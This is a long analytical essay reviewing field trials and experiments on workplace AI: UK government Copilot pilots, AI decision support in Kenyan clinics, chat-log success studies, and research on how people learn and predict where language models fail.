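Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a chatbot inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. The UK Department for Business and Trade gave it to 1,000 staff for the last three months of 2024, about 70% of them volunteers and the rest chosen at random. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the department asked them to keep a diary for a week, listing each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Only 300 usable diaries came back, 82% of them from volunteers.

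The department then sensibly counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting documents had the largest corrected saving, at 1.3 hours per task.

To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people at work, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares those sessions with the corrected diary figures.

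| Task | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without | Time with / without (min:sec) | Hours saved per task in diaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 12:37 / 41:34 | 0.8 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 | 0.2 |
| Making slides | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 0.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 | 0.6 |

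Copilot users summarized reports much faster and better. They made slides faster but worse. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although people had recorded time savings there in their diaries. At least 74% of the diary entries on data analysis recorded satisfaction with Copilot, so people may not have noticed that it was doing badly.

These results are only suggestive. Only two or three people in each group did each task, and three whole-number marks can't average 1.5, so one result may be missing from the two worst scores. The tasks were also linked in pairs. The slide presented the Excel analysis and the email summarized the reports, so a mistake in the first task of a pair could have spoiled the second. Still, the department goes too far in concluding that the sessions and diaries show similar trends and that bias had little effect. Their results differ on data analysis, and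 the diaries did not measure accuracy in a way that could have revealed the problem with slides.

A second trial, at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, was much larger but did not include observed tasks. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not. Its main finding is that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

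The 19-minute figure is about the average of the eight estimates, not their sum. The estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. They add up to 155 minutes, so someone who did all eight tasks every day would save more than two and a half hours a day. Yet when the department asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than an hour a day.

The comparison also depends heavily on how the department adjusted for differences between the groups. Managers and colleagues had often nominated the users, and others had volunteered, so the users were keener on AI than most staff. Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimated saving from 11 minutes to 19. The department considers the higher figure more accurate, and it may be, but an unmeasured difference between the groups could change the estimate just as much.

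The departments' findings also differ on individual tasks. Staff at Work and Pensions reported saving 19 minutes a day on scheduling, while the Business and Trade diaries showed a loss of 0.6 hours each time, though from only 14 entries. Work and Pensions staff also reported saving 25 minutes a day on email, one of their largest savings. At the 13 seconds saved per email in the observed sessions, they would need to handle about 115 emails a day to save that much.

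Both trials support using Copilot for summaries. Both also suggest it was weak in Excel, though the evidence for this comes from the observed sessions at Business and Trade and interviews at Work and Pensions. Neither trial independently measured the quality of ordinary work, and Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

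Two studies in Nairobi used random assignment during real work. Penda Health runs a network of clinics where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

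In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI decision-support tool and compared the two groups across 39,849 patient visits. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were among the researchers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

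With the tool, errors fell by 32% in taking the patient's history, 16% in diagnosis, 13% in treatment and 10% in choosing tests. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Since they didn't know who had used the tool, this noise probably made the tool's effect look smaller. A more serious problem is that they saw only the notes, so a clinician who responds to an alert by writing down a follow-up plan will get a better rating whether or not the patient hears more about it.

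AI Consult was better at detecting errors in diagnosis than in the choice of tests. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where its last mark for diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For tests, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour gave almost no indication of whether the clinician had chosen the right ones. The reduction in testing errors was also the smallest of the four and barely distinguishable from chance. A clinic using this version would have had good reason to trust its warnings about diagnosis more than those about tests.

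Automated graders rated the tool more favourably than the physicians did. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the model behind the tool, come from the same company and may be biased towards the same kinds of advice.

In the follow-up trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms or needed emergency care within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

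After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though this too could be due to chance. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Because the adjustment reversed the direction of the result, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted figure deserves much confidence. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures. Its results make a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

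In a sample of 2,000 visits, Kenyan family physicians again rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. Yet the researchers found no difference between the groups in several decisions, including whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, treated high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. But the tool may have improved the paperwork more than the care.

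Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them completely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. They may have been too harsh, because the clinician had met the patient and might have known something that wasn't in the record. But the kidney specialists in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial also ignored good advice, and they had no patient to examine.

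In the first study, the tool seems to have worked partly because Penda persuaded clinicians to act on its alerts. In the opening month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from more than a third to about 20%, but stayed near 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

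### Judging success from chat logs

AI companies hold records of far more work than researchers could observe in any trial. For a report published in January 2026, Anthropic had Claude analyse a million conversations from its chat app and a million transcripts from its programming interface, according to The Decoder. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person, how much education it required and whether the attempt had succeeded.

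Anthropic found that AI succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The summary *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) gives a success rate of 66% for tasks that require a college education. After accounting for failures, the company roughly halved its forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. The transcripts date from November 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but tests in which examiners set the work also show success falling on longer tasks.

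A transcript contains only what the user and the model wrote. If someone asks for a summary of a lease, gets one and writes "thanks", the task looks like a success. But the summary may have omitted the break clause, and a grader who hasn't seen the lease can't know. The user might also have thrown the summary away or spent an hour correcting it in Word. If the user stops writing, they may have got what they needed or given up. When Claude is used to grade Claude, it may also miss the same errors it missed when answering.

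Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for failures that users don't mention. They sampled about 27,000 conversations from people who had free access to ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025 in return for sharing their chats. AI models labelled each conversation for how skilfully the person used AI, how complex the task was and whether anything went wrong. A failure was visible if the user responded to it, for example by correcting the model, and invisible if the conversation continued without any such response.

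Signs of failure appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The most skilled users brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. They also noticed more failures, and 59% of their failed conversations had only visible failures, compared with 12% for the least skilled. They were more likely to recover at least part of what they wanted. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity and length, skill predicted success.

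Some of this result follows from how the study defined skill. The model that labelled the conversations counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill, and these actions also make failures visible. A skilled user whose first request worked perfectly would have had little reason to do either, and might have been labelled a novice. This would make skilled use look more closely tied to failure than it is. The study also labelled conversations rather than people, so it can't show that teaching someone to question an AI's answers would improve their results.

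By the published percentages, about 26% of the skilled users' conversations contained at least one invisible failure, compared with about 21% for the least skilled users. Both figures include conversations that also had a visible failure. The skilled users' rate may be higher because their tasks were harder, but pushing back on some errors did not keep them from missing others.

Even these figures probably understate invisible failures, because Potts and Sudhof counted a conversation as a success if the models found no sign of failure in it. A plausible wrong answer that neither the user nor the models detected would count as a success, and those are the errors a professional most needs to know about.

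### Tasks that never reach the records

Records of AI use can omit the tasks a model does worst, as the interviews at Work and Pensions show. Staff said they used Copilot for tasks that seemed to suit it and did the rest as before. Several had little use for it in Excel. At Business and Trade, data analysis made up only 48 of 1,424 diary entries, though this may partly reflect how much Excel work people had.

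Usage logs can hide most of a model's unevenness when staff choose which tasks to give it. Suppose an office has 100 emails and 100 spreadsheet jobs a month, and its assistant could do 90 of the emails properly but only 40 of the spreadsheet jobs. If staff bring it every email but only the 30 simplest spreadsheet jobs, and it succeeds at 24 of those, the logged success rates will be 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 50. If a manager read the log and told staff to send the assistant all their spreadsheet jobs, its success rate on them would fall from 80% to 40%.

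The same thing can make the decline in Anthropic's figures less steep. If people bring a hard task only when they expect Claude to manage it, the success rate on hard tasks will be higher in the logs than across all the hard tasks in their jobs. The size of this effect depends on how well people can judge what a model will get right, which logs alone can't show.

Staff at Work and Pensions also tended not to use Copilot for work they already knew well. They therefore used it more where they were less able to spot its mistakes, so a low number of reported errors is weak evidence that Copilot made few. In the Business and Trade pilot, 43% of those who returned a diary had never noticed Copilot present false information as fact, and the department couldn't tell whether they had encountered no false information or had failed to notice it.

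Court records have the opposite bias, since a filing enters Charlotin's database only when something has gone wrong. Combining the two kinds of record wouldn't produce a balanced picture, because they cover different tasks and neither includes work people kept away from AI.

Penda got around the problem by running the second version of AI Consult on every visit. The first version ran only when a clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*), and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. When a clinician didn't have access to the second version, Penda still ran it and stored the advice without displaying it. A law firm or benefits office could run AI in the background on a sample of its work, including tasks its staff would never hand over, without showing staff the output, and have experts grade the answers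 before anyone relied on them.

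## Experiments on predicting and learning where models fail

Grading a sample of an AI's work would show an office where the AI fails, but the staff would still have to remember the weak spots and recognize them in new tasks. In Gans's theory, a systematic tester is certain to learn them eventually. Real users start with their own expectations, which proved hard to change in several experiments.

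### Expecting one ability to predict another

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems that scored about as well on each topic as the human partners, so differences between the estimates for AI and human partners mostly reflected what people believed about AI.

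Workers who saw no scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they thought they had got right themselves, but expected a human partner to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 questions per set above equally accurate people.

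Workers also expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together more than those of a person with similar scores. When the weaker AI systems did worse than expected overall, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had been underestimating the AI. Some of this caution was reasonable, because nobody saw more than 48 questions on a topic. But the same limit applied to human partners, and workers still found it easier to believe that a person was good at one topic and bad at another.

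These workers assumed nearly the opposite of Mitchell's view that skills go together in people but not in AI systems. The experiment used question-answering models older than GPT-4, and people who now use AI every day may have learned to expect more unevenness than they did.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing from one answer to another. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs more likely to prompt a change.

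A small language model trained on these responses could predict fairly well when people would revise an estimate. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so people seem to learn more from seeing a model fail.

Vafa and colleagues explained how a stronger model can do worse when people use it. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both might correctly decide to give A only arithmetic, but might trust B with all three subjects after seeing it solve advanced calculus. With 100 questions in each subject, A gets 100 right, while B gets 200 right and 100 wrong. B is the worse choice if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good.

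The evidence that this happens with real models is much weaker than the example. The researchers scored eight models by comparing people's predicted confidence with whether each model was right. For a user who would rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who needed to be 99% confident, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a far less capable model, had the best, 0.392.

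At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a model's wrong answers. The formula implies that this confidence is about 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a gap that may be due to chance, since the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The score also barely improves when a model makes fewer errors. If GPT-4 got 25 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60, and people accepted the wrong answers at the rates above, they would accept about 16 errors from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca, so GPT-4 would still be much safer to use.

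Some failures had little to do with the type of task. Llama-2, another model of the time, correctly tracked the positions of players in a football puzzle but failed on another puzzle with almost the same wording. Knowing which subjects Llama-2 was good at would not have helped a user avoid that error.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

People seem to assume that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They tested ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests. The August 2023 version got 82% right and was about as likely to fail an easy question as a hard one.

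Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that people find hard, although its accuracy barely depended on how hard people found them. For every extra 10 people in 100 who got a question wrong, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of answering correctly by 6.5 percentage points and their estimate of ChatGPT's by 3.2 points, about half as much. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one.

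Feedback only partly corrected this. In a second experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths question to a person or an AI, and after each choice they learned whether the answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both blue and green questions, while people were right 78% of the time on blue questions and 23% on green ones. The best policy was therefore to give blue questions to people and green ones to the AI.

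When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants found the best policy and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave the AI everything.

Projection probably doesn't explain all of the 34%. Someone who tried people and the AI on 15 blue questions each would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time. The mistake also had only a small effect on the score. Over ten questions of each colour, the best policy would get 14.4 right on average, giving everything to the AI would get 13.2, and giving everything to people would get 10.1. The difference between the two presentations is better evidence, since chance affected both groups. It suggests that a humanlike manner makes an AI's failures harder to learn.

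Strange errors can also drive people away from a useful tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents either reasonable or strange mistakes, all real, by Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly helpful. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a reasonable mistake would be to explain where to install one, and a strange one would be to recommend baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless. Of those who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones.

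A newer experiment found no clear effect of this kind. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, so the result doesn't depend on the abilities of an old model. Some participants saw all the errors on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Everyone then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

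People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a difference of about three cents, which is as much as two extra errors lowered bids.

Both studies may be right. In the diagram experiment, errors on simple tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI somewhat more, though they hardly affected the bids. Participants also saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether an AI fails where people expect and how clearly people can see where it fails.

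In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants also commonly misjudged how much time AI would save them, with no clear difference between easy and hard tasks. They expected to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task.

### Which failures are worth teaching

If people are bad at predicting where a model fails, an employer could teach them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for choosing which failure patterns to teach. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

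Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 office tasks, and 20 of them are among its 60 deadline calculations. This pattern has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong answers to 40 correct ones), so a third of the answers are wrong. If staff do these calculations themselves, the model makes 80 errors in the other 940 tasks, and its error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. But the staff also give up the model's 40 correct answers. Taking over the calculations is therefore worthwhile if an error does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

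High coverage alone is not enough. A pattern as broad as "anything complicated" might include 600 of the tasks and 80 of the errors, giving 80% coverage but an error ratio of only 0.15. If it stopped using the model for all these tasks, the office would cut the error rate to 5%, but it would also lose 520 correct answers and might get too little use from the model to justify buying it.

### Two attempts at teaching

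In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automatically generated lessons on when to rely on an AI. Their program looked for groups of similar tasks on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, participants tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on such tasks.

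The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 online workers in each group. In one task, workers spotted traffic lights in blurred street photographs with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5.

| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
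| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| MMLU questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped participants with traffic lights but not with the questions. Mozannar and colleagues point to GPT-3.5's 20-point lead over the participants. Knowing that a model is weak on a subject is little use to someone who is even weaker on it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar argument about hospitals: a model used as a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the doctor for the same reasons.

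There were also reasons to expect a small effect from the lessons. GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that it couldn't answer, which warned even people who had taken no lessons. All participants also saw a card describing the AI's accuracy before they started, so the comparison group had already learned something about it. Lessons might help professionals more, because they can usually do the work themselves when they decide not to rely on the model.

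Stringham and colleagues argued that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person can correctly decide not to trust a model and still get the question wrong. They asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues' program had produced and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants anticipated the AI's failures better the second time, and the average improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009).

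This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the improvement. People might have done better because they were seeing the questions for the second time, and no control group judged the questions twice without lessons. The participants may also have learned only that GPT-3.5, which was already old, made more mistakes than they had assumed. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends as participants, after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task.

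The results by subject suggest that people learned something specific but sometimes misapplied it. The share of correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. These figures for single subjects are imprecise because each person judged only 20 questions. The lessons mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. A lawyer who learns that a model is bad at filing deadlines could easily make the same mistake and start to distrust its good work on notice periods.

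Better lessons might have produced a bigger improvement. Stringham and colleagues tested methods of finding failure patterns on models whose patterns they already knew. Mozannar and colleagues' program never averaged more than 3.25 out of 5 for accuracy. Showing GPT-4o all of a model's errors and asking it what they had in common usually worked better.

### Fewer patterns in stronger models

The same study compared several models on 4,900 school maths problems sorted into 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five of the skills, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

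Stringham and colleagues note that one pattern is easier to learn than five. But learning only one would also protect people less. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still face almost 90% of its errors, which are spread across the other skills.

Part of the drop follows from the fixed cut-off, because a more accurate model has fewer skills on which it gets at least a third of its answers wrong. A lower cut-off would reveal more patterns in GPT-4o, but acting on these extra patterns would mean giving up more correct answers for every error avoided. At an error ratio of 0.1, staff would give up ten correct answers to avoid one mistake, which might make sense for drug doses but not for meeting notes.

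Both models are out of date, and models have improved a great deal at school maths. Harder professional work probably still has failure patterns worth teaching. GPT-5.5's repeated failures on the same PhysicianBench tasks may be an example.

### Learning by using a translator

People can also learn from practice, at least if they can check the AI's work. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. For each sentence, participants could keep the machine's version or replace it with a professional one. A separate program then tried to answer a question from the finished text. Participants earned points if it succeeded, minus a deduction for the professional sentences they had used, and lost points if it failed. In 11 of the 16 passages,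 the program would fail unless participants replaced a bad translation.

Participants with fluent or intermediate French gradually got better at paying only for the sentences that needed it. Those with basic French did not, and tended to buy more sentences to avoid losing points. The published accuracy figures imply that the fluent group still fixed only about six of the 11 damaging errors on average, and the basic group about five.

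Incomplete or unnatural sentences were among the easiest warning signs to learn. Participants had the most trouble learning that quality varied by topic, although translations of passages about sport were worse than those about science. This is discouraging for professional work, because a rule about topics would be useful there and strong models rarely write clumsy sentences. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating a model's answers.

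Han and colleagues also tried two kinds of help. Highlighting likely errors raised the share of correct answers from 64.6% to 70.0% but lowered the average final score from 46.9 points to 38.5, because people often spent points to replace whatever was highlighted. A written transcription improved both figures slightly. Only 15 people used each kind of help, with as few as four at a given level of French, so it isn't clear which is better.

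### Doctors, lawyers and officials

Almost all participants so far have been online workers, students or parents. No experiment appears to have had lawyers or officials learn a model's failure patterns and then predict its errors on new work. A few studies with clinicians are similar, but they mostly test whether participants resist wrong advice once they see it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. The trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences describes the intervention as a reminder of the model's baseline accuracy, together with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal could reduce overreliance, but it predicts errors for the doctor, so a doctor who does well with it might be no better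 at anticipating them without it.

Seeing an AI make errors can lower people's trust in it overall without teaching them where to be careful, in which case they will reject some of its good advice along with the bad. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and radiography students tended to follow an imperfect AI's diagnoses, and their trust in it fell after they received feedback.

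Knowing the subject helps people judge an AI's output, as knowing French did. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which non-experts trusted an AI's explanations whether they were right or wrong, but wrong advice did not mislead primary care providers. Experts can still trust an AI too much. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the very experienced radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had first seen ten correct ones, which the researchers included to build trust.

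*Radiology AI training and assessment*, a review of the field, lists among the questions still unanswered how radiologists can know when to override a wrong AI result. An experiment on this would not be especially difficult to run, in radiology or elsewhere. A benefits office could have experts mark the AI's work on a few hundred past cases, then teach half its officers the patterns in the errors. The other half would get general AI training of the same length, and both groups would then predict the AI's errors on new cases. This design would avoid the main weaknesses of Stringham and colleagues' study.

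### When a new model arrives

What people learn about a model may not be true of its successor, and new models are released quickly. Drozdov and colleagues' test of legal research covered 13 models released within five months.

Suppose the office with the deadline problem gets a new version that makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, only two of them in the 60 deadline calculations. If staff keep doing the deadlines themselves, they give up 58 correct answers, and the model makes 48 errors in the other 940 tasks, or 5.1%. That is slightly worse than the 5% they would get by using the model for everything. And if 15 of the errors are now in lease summaries, which the old version did well, staff may have stopped checking work that now needs it. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues wrote about a tradeoff between performance and compatibility in updates to human-AI teams.

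*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* provides some indirect evidence of how failure patterns change across models. It sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models on difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Missing knowledge explained 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but only 4% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A doctor who had learned to check for gaps in the model's knowledge of the disease would have found this much less useful with the stronger models. Ignoring key clues, however, explained 56% of GPT-3.5's errors and 73% of GPT-4o's, so checking for overlooked clues would still have been useful.

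Warning signs can also disappear. GPT-3.5's admissions that it couldn't answer may have protected people in Mozannar and colleagues' test. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) cites findings that newer models often gave authoritative but flawed answers to difficult questions, which older models were more likely to avoid. In its own tests, most of the newer models were also more prone than older ones to overstate how widely scientific results apply. This trend may not have continued, since Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but for a time it would have misled users who took an absence of doubt as a good sign.

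Some failure patterns persist in newer models. Every newer model that Huang and colleagues tried still did worse on Chinese court cases under old law than on those under new law, so a lawyer who had learned to check the dates would have been right to keep doing so.

An office can find out which of its rules are out of date by keeping a set of past tasks with known answers, sorted by kind, and running each new version of the model on it. If a model still gets a third of deadline calculations wrong, testing it on eight of them has about a 96% chance of catching at least one error. Random checks of everyday work would need to cover about 150 tasks for a similar chance, because errors in deadline calculations would turn up in only 2% of the work.

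## Predicting failure from capability profiles, task length and model confidence

An office can rerun past tasks to check whether a new model still fails at them. For untested work, staff have to predict failures from something they can measure beforehand. The experiments with parents and online workers found that people's intuition predicts failures poorly, and models' scores on general science questions explained less than half of the variation in their medical safety. Researchers have also tried to predict failure from the abilities a task demands, how long it takes a person, how confident the model is, and whether its answers agree with each other or with another model's.

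### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates test questions on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, one covers how unusual a question is, and one covers how much work it bundles together. Ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than a single sum, much as long rubrics lowered scores on Harvey's legal tasks.

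A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A puzzle about which groups overlap might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's beliefs. The researchers used the language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right.

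To predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model on that model's record of right and wrong answers. Its only inputs were the ratings and a measure of how easy each question was to guess. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

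The program's average AUROC was 0.84 when it had trained on other questions from the same tasks, 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A much larger program that read the questions themselves also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but 0.79 on withheld ones, so the ratings were most useful for unfamiliar tasks.

Suppose a model errs on 20% of an office's tasks and staff have time to check one task in five. Checking at random would catch 20% of the errors. If the predicted chances of success for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, checking the tasks with the lowest predicted chance of success would catch about 57% of the errors with an AUROC of 0.84, 52% with 0.81 and 45% with 0.75. This improves on random checking, but even the best of these predictors would leave more than two-fifths of the errors unchecked.

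The program was better at predicting how many answers would be wrong than which ones. Its predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on withheld benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on withheld tasks. If the 88% is that first AUROC, it is not the share of predictions that were correct. (Always predicting success would have been correct for 71% of GPT-4o's answers.) The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, and the final version may contain a different calculation.

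Predictions for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got worse faster than those for other models. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on withheld benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of test questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Today's stronger models would need even harder questions. The questions also required little verbal expression or understanding of other people, so the results are weak evidence about tasks like writing to a bereaved client.

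### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Prunty and colleagues adapted this method to the workplace. They began with 18 abilities that many jobs require, such as planning and working memory. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rated how much of each ability every test question required. The two models' ratings hardly agreed on two abilities, so the researchers dropped those. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, because questions that required one ability often required others too. If every question requires both planning and mental simulation, researchers can't tell from a wrong answer which one the model lacks.

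This left 19,535 usable questions from 22 existing benchmarks. For each ability a question demands, the model's margin is its level of that ability minus the level demanded. A prediction has to combine these margins into one number, *z*, and convert it into a chance of success with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). A constant offset can also raise or lower *z* for every question.

Suppose a letter about an appeal requires clear writing and a correct deadline. The model's writing ability is 3 above what the letter demands, and its ability to calculate dates is 1 below. With no offset, averaging the margins gives *z* = 1 and a 73% chance of success. If only the weakest ability counts, *z* = −1 and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a compromise called a soft minimum:

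*z* = −ln[(*e*^−3 + *e*^1)/2] = −0.33,

which gives 42%.

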